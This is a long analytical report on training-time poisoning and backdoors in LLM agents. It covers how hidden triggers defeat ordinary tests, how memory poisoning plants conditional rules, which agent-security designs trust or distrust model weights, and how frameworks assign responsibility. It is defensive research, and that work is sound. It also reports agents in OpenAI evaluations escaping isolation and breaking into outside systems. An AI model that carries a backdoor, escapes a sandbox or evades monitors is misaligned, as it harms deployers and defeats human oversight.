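# Training-time data poisoning in the security design of deployed AI agents: who is responsible, what each party can control, and what risk remains

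## What training-time poisoning is and who takes part in building an agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained model, usually a large language model, to choose actions, and then carries them out with little or no human involvement. Training-time poisoning happens before the agent is built. An attacker corrupts the data or the process the model learns from so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants.

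Tampered components are an old problem in software, but engineers can often find the flaw by auditing open-source code. An organisation that deploys a language model may have no comparable way to find a vulnerability in the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up. This comparison comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as NIST AI 100-2e2025. The taxonomy has no legal force. NIST intends it as a common language for security specialists and machine-learning researchers, who often use different words for the same attack.

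### The agent, its model and its harness

Vassilev and colleagues describe an agent as a loop in which software sends a prompt to a model, processes the output (for instance, by calling a function that the output names), and puts the result into the next prompt. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) likewise divides an agent into at least one generative model and the "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. This software is also commonly called the harness. According to Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the harness prepares the text that the model receives, keeps sessions and memory, runs tool calls, supplies credentials and applies approval rules.

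The division matters for security because the model only produces output, and the harness determines whether that output moves money or deletes a file. As Matsuoka points out, the same hidden malicious rule might produce only odd text in a chat window, fail harmlessly in a read-only sandbox, or do serious damage where the harness includes a command line and cloud credentials.

An agent in a company's accounts department might read supplier e-mail, look up records and schedule payments. When an invoice arrives, the harness places it in the model's context, the text available to the model at that moment, along with standing instructions and a list of tools it can use. The model outputs a request to look up the purchase order, and the harness runs the lookup and adds the record to the context. The model then outputs a payment request specifying the amount, account and date, and the harness passes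 it to the bank if its permissions allow.

### The stages of training and who runs them

The model in such an agent goes through several rounds of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. Instruction tuning, which Vassilev and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, then trains it to imitate example answers from a much smaller dataset. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a high reward. In Vassilev and colleagues' example pipeline, the reward comes from a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers.

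The model provider, the organisation that trains the base model and then releases or hosts it, normally runs all of these stages but does not write most of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training data, and that much text has to come from many sources. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the page that a later download will fetch. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning may draw on large numbers of human contributors, any of whom could submit bad examples.

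Training can also continue after the provider has finished. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, usually by the application builder, the organisation that turns a model into an agent by adding instructions, tools and memory. With a hosted model, which customers use through the provider's service without holding the weights, the builder uploads examples and the provider runs the job. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the builder or a stranger can do the training without the provider. The result is often an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour when loaded with it. The deployer, which is often also the application builder, runs the agent on its own work and bears the consequences.

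### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as interference with a model during training. They call it data poisoning when the attacker controls part of the training data, and model poisoning when the attacker controls the model's parameters, for example by publishing a malicious pretrained model. Planting bad pages on the web requires far less access than editing weights, and poisoning a relatively small portion of the dataset can be enough.

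The attacks also differ in their effect. Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall, so developers can usually catch it from a drop in accuracy or similar measures. A backdoor is learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular condition, called the trigger, occurs, and it leaves ordinary performance unchanged. BadNets (2017), the first published case, added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels. The classifier then put any picture with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. Vassilev and colleagues call the patch a "backdoor pattern" and treat "trojan" as more or less a synonym. They use a separate term, "targeted poisoning", for attacks that change the result on a few chosen inputs. Backdoors and targeted poisoning are hard to separate for language models, since their example of targeted poisoning is a model that gives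 degenerate answers to queries containing a trigger word.

Matsuoka writes a backdoor as a conditional policy, a policy being a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In slightly simplified form:

$$
\pi(a \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
\pi_{\text{mal}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1,\\
\pi_{\text{ben}}(a \mid x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0.
\end{cases}
$$

Here *a* is an output or action, and *x* is the system's full input: the current message, retrieved documents, tool descriptions, stored memory and the state of the harness. *T*(*x*) equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the malicious distribution to work reliably when *T*(*x*) = 1 and the system to be as useful as normal when *T*(*x*) = 0. The attacker also wants few accidental activations, since each one risks discovery.

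For the payment agent, *T* might equal 1 when an invoice combines a certain product code with a certain phrase about delivery. The model then sends the harness a request to pay an account named in the e-mail rather than the one on file. It handles all other invoices normally.

Ordinary tests cover only the benign distribution because they sample ordinary inputs, and the attacker has chosen a trigger condition that ordinary inputs do not meet. Suppose that one realistic invoice in a million meets the condition by chance. A suite of 10,000 independently drawn test invoices then has about a 1% chance of including at least one. Running the suite again on the same invoices does not raise that chance, and the attacker designed the poisoning to produce a perfect score on such tests. After deployment these odds no longer apply, because the attacker can send a triggering invoice on purpose.

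Agents make the search for triggers harder still. A trigger need not be a strange string of characters. Matsuoka lists dates, combinations of two or three ordinary trade terms, the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions, and circumstances that build up over several conversation turns. A tester who questions the model through a chat window never shows it the tool list or permissions of the real payment system, so a trigger that depends on them cannot fire. Clean results from the chat window therefore do not show that the same model will behave safely in a different harness.

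The range of possible triggers also affects how much the attacker has to do at the time of the attack. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature on predictive models, such as image classifiers, that require control over both the training data and the later input. If an agent reads e-mail from outside, an attacker can control the later input by sending one message, and if the trigger is a date, the attacker does not need to send anything.

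### Attacks that leave the same traces

Suppose the agent pays a genuine supplier's invoice into a thief's account. The log shows that the agent read an e-mail, looked up a record and scheduled a payment. A backdoor in the weights, a false entry in the agent's memory, an instruction hidden in the e-mail, or ordinary malware that arrived in a model file could each produce that log. Matsuoka stresses that attacks like these can leave the same sequence of tool calls but require different forensic evidence and different repairs.

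| Attack | What the attacker changes | Does clearing the context remove it? | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-level poisoning | The learned weights of the base model, of a fine-tuned version or of an adapter | No | Whoever controls the weights, by replacing them with a version known to be good |
| Memory poisoning | Stored notes, past cases or reference documents that the harness loads again later | No: the content returns the next time the harness retrieves it | The application builder or deployer, by rebuilding the store from records of known origin |
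| Indirect prompt injection | An e-mail, web page or document that the agent reads during a task | Yes, unless the agent has already copied the content elsewhere | The deployer, by clearing the context and quarantining the carrier |
| Malicious code in a model file | Ordinary software that runs when a machine loads the file | No | The deployer's engineers, by rebuilding the machine and changing every credential within its reach |

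Only the provider of a hosted model can repair its base weights. The customer can switch to another model or version, or stop using the service. Holders of an open-weight model can replace the files themselves if they know of a clean copy. More training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite some experiments in which backdoors persisted after downstream users fine-tuned the model, and others in which they survived additional safety training.

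The NIST vocabulary has no separate term for memory poisoning. The nearest case is poisoning a knowledge base from which a model retrieves documents, which Vassilev and colleagues classify as indirect prompt injection. They group attacks by the attacker's capability, in this case what they call resource control. The attacker alters something the model takes in at run time, without changing the weights. For cleanup, however, it is more useful to group attacks by whether they persist. An instruction in one e-mail normally disappears with the context, whereas the same instruction in the agent's memory returns in later sessions.

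Messages to an agent can also plant a backdoor in its memory. Matsuoka describes a two-step attack in which a first message leads the agent to store a conditional rule and a later, innocent-looking message activates it. The system then follows the two-part formula above even though its weights are clean. Replacing the model would not remove this rule, and wiping the memory would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

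Malicious code in a model file is the most conventional of these attacks. Some file formats, such as Python's Pickle, can execute code while the model loads. Software-supply-chain scanners find such code more easily than they find a learned backdoor, and Matsuoka adds that its presence does not show that anyone tampered with the weights. The NIST terms are a little loose here, since Vassilev and colleagues also use "model poisoning" for cases where a supplier's component contains malicious code. Edited chat templates are a middle case. A downloaded model usually comes with a chat template, a short piece of text that arranges messages before the model receives them. An attacker who edits the template can change the agent's behaviour without changing the weights, so comparing the weights alone would not reveal the change.

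Poisoning also requires an attacker. NIST keeps a separate category for models that no one has compromised but that still threaten security, for example by pursuing an objective their developers did not intend. People who use an agent, such as staff in an accounts department, may find it hard to tell such a model from a poisoned one.

### Three versions of the payment agent

The same agent can rest on different chains of suppliers. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, analyses foundation models, fine-tuning and agents as separate use cases because the relevant threats change with the design. The payment agent combines these use cases and comes in three versions. In each version, the company writes its own harness, so it is both application builder and deployer. If it had bought a finished agent, the vendor would be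 the application builder.

Version A uses a hosted model as supplied. The model provider trained the model and runs it. The pretraining text came from websites and dataset publishers, and people wrote and compared answers for the later stages of training. The company contributes instructions, tools and records, but no training data. It never holds the weights, and any poisoning in them happened before the provider supplied the model.

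Version B uses a hosted model that the company has fine-tuned on its past cases. It involves everyone behind version A, plus the employees who handled the old invoices, perhaps a contractor who labelled them, and outside suppliers whose e-mails are part of the training data. The company chooses the examples, while the provider runs the training and keeps the resulting weights, so neither sees the whole process. Vassilev and colleagues count access to a public fine-tuning interface as a form of model control, even though the customer never holds the weights.

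Version C runs a downloaded open-weight model with a third-party adapter on the company's own machines. The model provider released the weights and has no part in running the agent. Someone else trained the adapter, on data the company may know nothing about. A public repository distributed both files, and another volunteer may have quantised the base model, which means compressing it to fit smaller hardware. Matsuoka names several possible sources of a backdoor: the original developer, a later fine-tuner, the author of an adapter or merged model, the person who quantised the model, and a compromised distribution service. Unlike the customer of a hosted model, the company holds every file and can replace any of them. But it may have no contract with the adapter's author and may not know who that is.

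There is no agreement on how much each of these parties owes the deployer, or even on what information they should share. In January 2026, NIST was still asking what documentation from model developers would help people who build agents on their models assess security, and whether the answer differs between open and closed models.

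## How agent security designs decide whether to trust the model

The designer of an agent's protections must decide what to rely on. The company with the payment agent could assume that the model tries to do its job and that only the incoming e-mails are hostile. Or it could assume that the model itself may request a fraudulent payment. Security engineers record this choice in a threat model, a statement of what they want to protect, against whom, and what they take for granted.

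### Threat models and the trusted computing base

A threat model starts with the assets. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on tool-using agents, lists the private data an agent can reach, the credentials it holds, the machines it runs on and the integrity of its behaviour. The threat model then describes what an attacker can read, write or control. *SoK* describes five kinds of attacker, from an outsider who only types prompts to a supply-chain attacker who might poison a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) before the operator loads it. The threat model also includes assumptions, which cover whatever the designer does not defend. For the payment agent, the assets include the company's money, the attacker can send invoices, and one assumption might be that the bank's systems work correctly.

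A system's trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for its security to hold. "Trusted" means that the system depends on these components, whether or not they are reliable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, lists the host operating system, the sandbox that isolates the agent, the security policy, and the reference monitor, which is the software that checks each requested action against the policy. When the model requests a payment, the monitor might confirm that the account is on file and the amount is under a limit before the bank tool runs. If the monitor works correctly, a misbehaving model cannot make a payment that breaks the policy, but a bug in the monitor can defeat the system's security.

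An old standard in computer security requires a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough for people to validate. *Kairos* (2026) adopts these criteria for agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) uses them to audit existing defences and concludes that only checks outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. Model weights would fit badly in a trusted computing base built on this standard, since nobody can validate them by inspection. But a design may still depend on the weights even if it excludes them from the base. *AGATE* (2026) makes the same point about the harness, where a mechanism still depends on the parts of the host system it uses, even when its designers exclude the rest of the harness from the base.

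### How an exclusion makes a guarantee conditional

Let *W* mean that the weights contain no backdoor, *E* that the enforcement software works correctly, and *G* that the agent never pays an unapproved account. A design that relies on the weights establishes

$$
W \land E \Rightarrow G
$$

and does not establish *G* alone. If the weights are poisoned, the implication is still true, but it no longer tells the deployer anything about *G*. The agent may or may not be safe.

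Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, give a bound that shows how much can hang on this. They consider a defence that removes a forbidden string, such as a thief's account number, from everything the model reads. The model can then output the string only by inventing it, which happens with probability at most *δ*. If the defence fails to remove the string with probability *q*, and a separate validator misses a bad request with probability at most *r*, the risk of an executed violation is at most

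$$
r\,\bigl(q + (1-q)\,\delta\bigr).
$$

With illustrative values of *q* = 0.02, *δ* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.1, the bound is about 0.2%. A small *δ* is plausible for an unpoisoned model, which is unlikely to produce an account number it has never read. A poisoned model can have the number stored in its weights, so *δ* may be close to 1 on a triggering input. The bound then rises to 10%, and only the validator still provides protection. Alpay and Alpay state that their threat model excludes compromised weights and poisoned training data.

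A deterministic defence can also depend on trusting the model. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label data by its secrecy and the reliability of its source. Their software can refuse a consequential action whenever untrusted data is in the model's context, but they treat the language models themselves as trusted. Suppose a backdoor makes the model request a payment on a certain date, while the context holds only the company's own records. Every label would read "trusted" and this check would allow the payment, because the labels record where the data came from and the malicious instruction came from the model's weights.

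### Designs that rely on the weights

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) is unusually explicit about trusting the model. It analyses OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people direct through instant messages and extend with plug-ins. The paper places the "foundational model weights" in the trusted computing base, together with the agent's kernel, the hardware, the operating system and the software that runs the model, and it puts weight poisoning out of scope. The supply-chain attacker it considers can distribute a malicious plug-in but not a malicious model.

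Other papers set similar limits. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) limits attackers to "operational means rather than training-time manipulation". *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) excludes supply-chain attacks as a class, without mentioning model weights.

More commonly, designs specify what the attacker can modify. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) assumes an adversary who can compromise any external channel, including user inputs, tool outputs, tool descriptions and conversation history, but cannot directly modify the model weights or the harness code. Its defence filters what enters the context, verifies proposed tool calls, restricts privileges and rolls back after an attack. On average, it cut the rate of unsafe behaviour by about 38% and attack success by about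 42% compared with an unprotected agent. The filtering and verification steps can call a separate judge model, so any assumption about weights must also cover the judge.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) similarly assumes that the adversary cannot modify the model's parameters or the deployed harness. Its system uses language models to study failed runs and rewrite the harness's defences. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker cannot change the model or its system prompt, and *AttriGuard* (2026) rules out changes to the user's input, the system prompt and the weights.

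### What "cannot modify the weights" leaves open

Read literally, this formula covers only tampering while the agent is in operation. If *θ*₀ is the weights on delivery and *θ*ₜ is the weights at some later time, it means that *θ*ₜ = *θ*₀. A model poisoned in pretraining can satisfy this condition because its backdoor is already present in *θ*₀.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an attacker who falls into this gap. The attacker acts as a model provider and releases weights that already link a trigger to a malicious action, so nobody needs to change them afterwards. Lin and colleagues' use of "directly" raises a further doubt, because someone who plants text on the web changes the weights only through the provider's training run.

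In two of the scenarios that Ruan and colleagues test, an attacker has contaminated the agent's memory or an add-on skill before the evaluation begins. Their defence reduced attack success to 6.7% for contaminated memory and 10.2% for poisoned skills. They test no scenario in which the agent starts with poisoned weights. They treat the model's parameters as fixed, which could mean that they consider the weights sound, or only that nobody alters them during the test.

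For the fine-tuned payment agent (version B), the formula may be false even when taken literally, because each round of fine-tuning changes the weights and a supplier whose e-mails enter the training set has some influence over that change.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) sorts threat models by adversary: an attacker who targets the finished model through its inputs, one who posts poisoned data in public sources, one who redistributes altered weights as the originals, an insider at the developer, and the developer itself. An author who says which of these adversaries are excluded leaves readers much less to guess.

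### Designs that do not trust the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a process running under an operating system. An operating system checks each program's requests, so its security does not depend on the program being well-meaning. The position paper neither assumes nor excludes backdoors in the model's parameters, and its security argument should hold whichever model the agent uses. It also treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base, so every interface the model can reach has to withstand hostile requests. This matters because, in one incident the paper discusses, OpenAI agents in internal evaluations got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

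Other designs apply the same idea to particular mechanisms. *Kairos* assumes that the agent may be fully adversarial. Every effect that leaves the agent's isolated environment must pass a monitor. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and no refused effect becomes visible outside. *Agent libOS* (2026) allows for an adversary who controls the model's output. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model itself as the adversary and rests its guarantee on a small, isolated checker.

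These guarantees also depend on conditions, but the conditions concern ordinary software and a written policy. The guarantees are also limited in scope. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's stored memory, describes the models that read the memory as "isolated from the attacker, not assumed benign". Its theorems hold even if those models behave maliciously. However, its threat model excludes mix-ups among values the user has typed or endorsed, which it classes as a loss of usefulness. If the payment agent worked this way, a poisoned model could pay the wrong supplier from the approved list without violating the theorems.

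Several backdoor defences distrust one model but still rely on another, or on some ability of the poisoned one. *TraceGuard* (2026) treats the main model as fully untrusted, since it may have been poisoned in pretraining or fine-tuning. It relies on a verifier model and assumes the defender can guarantee that model's integrity. *SpecGuard* (2026) monitors how often a main model accepts words proposed by a smaller draft model. Its primary setting has a compromised main model and a clean draft model, but it also examines a poisoned draft model. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) assumes the agent has a backdoor but can still analyse its task and explain its reasoning.

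Dehghantanha's survey takes both positions. It puts the core weights in the trusted computing base but also calls the language model an "untrusted code generator" whose output the system must validate before execution. The two statements are compatible if validation is incomplete. If a validator caught every harmful action, safety would not depend on trusting the weights, so including them in the trusted computing base implies that some harmful actions will pass validation.

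The table lists the assumptions of twelve designs and frameworks. "Not settled" means the assumption as worded fits both a sound model and one poisoned before deployment.

| Work | Assumption about the model | Weights poisoned before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | The agent's configuration, including its language models, is trusted | Excluded by implication |
| Kim and colleagues | Supply-chain attacks are out of scope | Excluded, if a poisoned model counts as a supply-chain attack |
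| Shi and colleagues | The attacker cannot change the model or its system prompt | Not settled |
| Deng and colleagues | Foundational weights belong to the trusted computing base | Excluded by name |
| Siu and colleagues | Attackers do not manipulate training | Excluded by name |
| Lin and colleagues | The attacker cannot directly modify the weights or harness code | Not settled |
| *AttriGuard* | The attacker cannot modify the user's input, the system prompt or the weights | Not settled |
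| Ruan and colleagues | The attacker cannot modify the parameters or the harness | Not settled |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | The model is untrusted, with or without a backdoor | Covered |
| *Agent libOS* | The attacker may control the model's output | Covered |
| *Kairos* | The agent and its model may be fully adversarial | Covered |
| Wu and colleagues | The model is the adversary | Covered |

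"Covered" applies only to the properties each design enforces. A work does not belong in that group just because its suppliers distrust one another. In *AgenTEE* (2026), model, agent and application providers do not trust one another, but the threat is that one will learn another's secrets, such as proprietary weights.

### Is the exclusion justified?

One reason to exclude poisoning is that another party controls training. Shi and colleagues assume a fixed model because agents are usually black boxes to outsiders. This assumption fits an attacker who e-mails a running agent fairly well, but not one who planted text on web pages before training, because that attack requires no access to the agent. Lack of control over training explains why a paper about harnesses offers no fix for poisoned weights, but it is not evidence that the weights are sound. Builders treat incoming e-mail as hostile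 because they do not control it.

Tractability is a better reason, and *Progent* shows what the assumption buys. A language model reads the user's task and writes a policy listing the tool calls the task needs. As the agent works, the model may propose changes. A deterministic check then accepts a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

$$
A(P') \subseteq A(P),
$$

where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Anything that adds permissions needs approval. With this system, attack success on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent's tools return, fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. But a model wrote the initial policy. Shi and colleagues' main tests used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. If such a model had a backdoor, its first policy could already permit the attacker's payment, and later reductions need not remove it. Builders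 can limit this danger with fixed rules written by hand or by reviewing the first policy, and *Progent* supports both. They then do more of the work that the model was supposed to save.

Designs that drop the assumption tend to prove less. The guarantees in *Kairos* hold regardless of how its monitor decides, so they cannot show that the monitor decides well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise treats verifying that a policy captures what the user meant as an open research problem.

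Kim and colleagues give a third reason for exclusion: "orthogonal defenses" can deal with supply-chain attacks. Separate measurement is sensible, because a test that changed the model and the harness together would not show which one had failed. Let *F* mean that a single attempted attack succeeds. Then

$$
P(F) \le P(F \mid W) + P(\neg W).
$$

Runtime experiments are meant to estimate *P*(*F* | *W*), the chance of failure with sound weights. Suppose that chance is 1% and the deployer puts the chance of a relevant backdoor, *P*(¬*W*), at 2%. The bound on the overall chance of failure is then 3%, and a better harness that cuts the 1% to 0.1% lowers the bound only to 2.1%. These figures are hypothetical, and a deployer has no obvious place to look up *P*(¬*W*). The defences may also be less independent than the word "orthogonal" suggests. Kim and colleagues split the agent into a privileged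 part that handles trusted data and a restricted part that handles untrusted data. If one poisoned model runs both parts, the privileged part is poisoned too.

One argument against excluding compromised models from the threat model is that a company that pays a thief loses the same sum whether the instruction came from an e-mail or the behaviour was trained into the model's weights. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore defines its objective as preventing prohibited actions regardless of their cause. This argument favours goals such as "no payment to an unapproved account" over "no prompt injection", because anyone can then check whether the goal is still met when the model is compromised.

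The usual experiments also do not test the assumption. AgentDojo puts the attack in tool results, and a dormant backdoor in the tested model would leave the scores unchanged. Alpay and Alpay's measure could hide even an active backdoor. They run each task once with an adversarial input and once with a harmless one, then subtract the violations in the harmless run. A backdoor that made the model choose the forbidden action on a particular date would cause violations in both runs, and the subtraction would cancel them. Works that treat the model as untrusted can have the same gap. For example, the eleven attacks analysed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* all come from external adversaries. Testing is feasible, however. *Malice in Agentland* tests a backdoored base model on 25 airline tasks from an existing agent benchmark, and harness designers could use a similar model in their own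 evaluations.

Readers may also mistake a conditional result for an unconditional one. Deng and colleagues call their threat analysis "comprehensive" in the abstract, but state only later, in the threat model, that it excludes weight poisoning. Lin and colleagues argue that their four layers are sufficient because they leave "no unprotected stage", but the stages they count (input, decision, execution and state update) all come after training. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), lists backdoors and poisoning among the external threats to agents, so its readers could easily expect a full analysis to include them. This evidence of misreading is indirect because it comes from the papers' wording, not from a study of readers.

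On balance, leaving poisoned weights out of the threat model is reasonable in a paper that tests one runtime defence and tells readers which of the defence's properties fail if the weights are bad. It is much harder to defend in a work that claims to cover the security of a whole agent. Matsuoka considers it hard to rule out a hidden compromise in everything that can change in an agent system, but straightforward to constrain one at carefully designed boundaries. If a check outside the model, such as a list of approved accounts, can enforce a property by itself, designers gain little by assuming that the weights are sound. A choice between two approved suppliers still depends on the model's judgement, so a company that uses a design that excludes poisoning for that choice also relies on the untested assumption that the weights are sound.

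## Who is made responsible for poisoning in frameworks and law

A company that assumes its model's weights are sound relies on whoever trained the model. Several industry frameworks, some US government guidance and the EU AI Act describe what the trainer should do about poisoning and what the company should do itself. These documents are hard to compare because they deal with different kinds of responsibility. A party is able to mitigate poisoning if it has enough access to prevent the attack or limit the damage. It is accountable if it has to answer for a component when something goes wrong. It is liable if a court or regulator can make it pay.

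Control over the training data, accountability for it and the financial loss from poisoning can fall on different parties. Suppose an attacker plants web pages that teach a hosted model to pay a certain account on a certain date. Only the model provider could have filtered out those pages, and a framework may also name the provider as accountable for its training data. But the company that deployed the agent loses the money, and gets it back only if a contract or a law entitles it to compensation.

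### Base training data

The simplest division of responsibility comes from *Risks*, the risk map in Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). It distinguishes Model Creators, who train or develop models "for use by themselves or others", from Model Consumers, who use models to build products. Each risk has a "Who can mitigate" line, which for data poisoning lists only Model Creators. The entry covers data that an attacker alters during training or tuning, in storage, or before an organisation collects it. Google also lists only Model Creators for "model source tampering", which includes changes to the weights.

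The heading refers to ability, but the map's introduction calls the same party "responsible for enacting the controls". Google does not say what a consumer can demand from a creator that fails to enact them.

Consumers also have to deal with poisoning under a separate entry, "rogue actions", which covers unintended actions that an agent carries out through its tools. Google lists poisoning among the possible causes and names only Model Consumers as able to mitigate the risk. So if the hosted model in version A has a backdoor, it falls to the provider to deal with the corrupted training data and to the company to deal with the fraudulent payment. For rogue actions, Google's *Controls* recommends limits on the agent's permissions, user approval, logging and validation of the model's output. For every risk, it also calls for both parties to test for weaknesses, watch for attacks and monitor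 residual risk.

In its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, sets out the principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party. The framework divides an AI system into five layers, from business use at the top to the model's supply chain at the bottom, and describes eight roles, or "personas", across them. It makes the model provider responsible for training data governance. The provider should verify where data comes from, track it from raw text to finished model, secure the training infrastructure and sign the result cryptographically. Data providers, such as dataset publishers, have a separate role and should check data quality and track provenance.

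CoSAI does not name an owner for data poisoning specifically. Its appendix provides a prompt that users can give to a language model to map Google's risk categories, including data poisoning, to risk owners, control owners and a person with authority to accept the risk. Each organisation therefore has to assign these roles itself, and two organisations could easily assign them differently.

In the framework's worked example, a prompt injection attack gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes customers' personal data. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for the base model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for isolation between customers, the application developer for safeguards and data access, and the deploying organisation for classifying its data and for its incident procedures. The example suggests that, in a poisoning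 case, the provider of a backdoored model would be responsible for the weights, and the company for letting an unapproved payment request reach the bank.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) accompanies the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls in 18 domains. Under the guidelines, an application provider is "responsible and accountable" for controls in its own infrastructure and in the products it develops. In risk-based audits, the Alliance wants application providers to focus on integration security, input and output validation, and user protection.

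The boundary is less clear in the Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidance, which applies to every kind of provider. It lists training datasets among the evidence providers should document and calls for traceability between training data, model versions and deployed systems. The builder of version A has no base training data to document. The guidance limits audits to each provider's own scope, so the sensible reading is that builders document only the data from their own training runs.

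Google and CoSAI both make the organisation that trained the model responsible for its base training data, and the Alliance's definition of an application provider fits that division. This division works well when an outsider plants bad data and an honest provider has a chance to catch it. However, NIST's request for information lists "models with intentionally placed backdoors" separately from models compromised by data poisoning. If the provider placed the backdoor, or an insider did so using the provider's access, making the provider responsible for prevention gives the deployer little protection.

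### Fine-tuning data

In version B, the company chooses old invoices and e-mails as training examples, and the provider runs the job. Under Google's definitions, which fit this case only roughly, a company that trains a model for its own use is a Model Creator, even if it is a Model Consumer in every other respect. Only creators can apply training data sanitization, the control for finding and removing poisoned examples, so the company should apply it to its own e-mails. But the provider is also a creator, and SAIF has no rule for dividing the work between two creators of one model.

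CoSAI's table of responsibilities marks the model provider as "Accountable" and the application developer as "Responsible" for "model fine-tuning and customization". In charts of this type, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the outcome. Read literally, the table makes the provider answer for a fine-tuned model even when the customer picked the training examples, which providers may dislike. Another CoSAI table, for managed AI platforms, assigns "training data management" and "fine-tuning decisions" to the customer.

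The two tables are compatible if the provider is responsible for the fine-tuning service and the customer for the training examples. That would be reasonable, since the provider cannot know which supplier e-mails are genuine. But CoSAI does not state this division, and a company that fine-tunes a model only for itself could fall under either of two CoSAI roles. Application developers may carry out "light customization", for which CoSAI's examples are prompt engineering and retrieval. Model providers tune models, and the role includes those who significantly modify an existing model for distribution.

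The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes ranked lists of software risks, focuses on the attack and mostly does not name the parties involved. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers manipulated data in pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding, the step that turns text into numerical vectors. Different parties can carry out different countermeasures in the entry. A company can vet its data vendors and keep versions of its dataset to make later changes visible. Monitoring the training loss, a measure of the model's error during training, requires access to the training run. In version B only the provider has that access, so a builder cannot monitor the loss unless the provider shares the figures. A builder using the entry as a checklist has to work out which items it can carry out itself.

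Definitions of "data poisoning" also differ. OWASP includes embedding data in its definition, so corrupted documents in a search index could count as data poisoning, whereas the NIST taxonomy classifies them as indirect prompt injection. Two parties could therefore sign a contract about "data poisoning" and disagree over whether it covers the company's document store.

### Downloaded models and third-party adapters

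In Version C, the company stores the model files, which changes the controls it can use. Google maps five controls to data poisoning. Four are available both to creators and to "Model Consumers (if storing models)": keeping an inventory of models and data, restricting access to them, protecting their integrity, and using secure tools. The risk map lists data poisoning under creators alone, so it doesn't show that consumers who store models can also act against it.

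These four controls mainly protect against changes made after the company receives a file, such as an intruder replacing the adapter on the company's server. If the adapter's author trained it on poisoned data before publication, the company could inventory, lock down and verify the file and still run a backdoored model. Only the fifth control, sanitizing the training data, directly addresses that problem, and it remains the creator's responsibility.

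CoSAI gives the company far more responsibility. Its closest category is infrastructure as a service, in which a customer runs its own models on rented machines. CoSAI's examples include the open models Llama and Mistral. The customer has "full accountability for training data governance and model behavior". Yet the framework's supply-chain layer assigns responsibility for training data governance to foundation model providers, and it names Meta, which trained Llama, as one of them. The conflict is clearer in a summary table, which marks the model layer under this arrangement as both "provider-managed" and "customer-owned", a label CoSAI defines as full customer accountability.

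The two statements cannot both be right if each component has exactly one accountable party. The more workable interpretation is that the original developer is accountable for how it trained the model, and the customer for the decision to use it. The customer cannot govern a dataset that it has never seen and that someone else has already finished using, but it can decline a model that comes with too little information. "Full accountability" then means that the customer has nobody within the framework to pass the blame to, which fairly describes version C even if the wording overstates what the customer controls.

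The company also takes on CoSAI's model-serving role, which includes preventing the "execution of malicious or compromised artifacts". The company can prevent a tampered file from running, but the integrity checks in this role cannot stop a backdoor that the adapter's author trained in, because the file is exactly what the author published.

Neither Google's pages nor CoSAI's framework has a separate category for adapters. Under Google's definitions, an adapter's author is a Model Creator. Under CoSAI's, the author probably counts as a model provider that modifies an existing model for distribution, and should therefore publish documentation and disclose vulnerabilities. Voluntary frameworks are weakest here because, while a large provider may accept CoSAI's division of responsibilities in a contract, an anonymous volunteer who uploaded an adapter to a public repository has made no such agreement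 and may have published the poisoned file on purpose.

### Guidance written for agents

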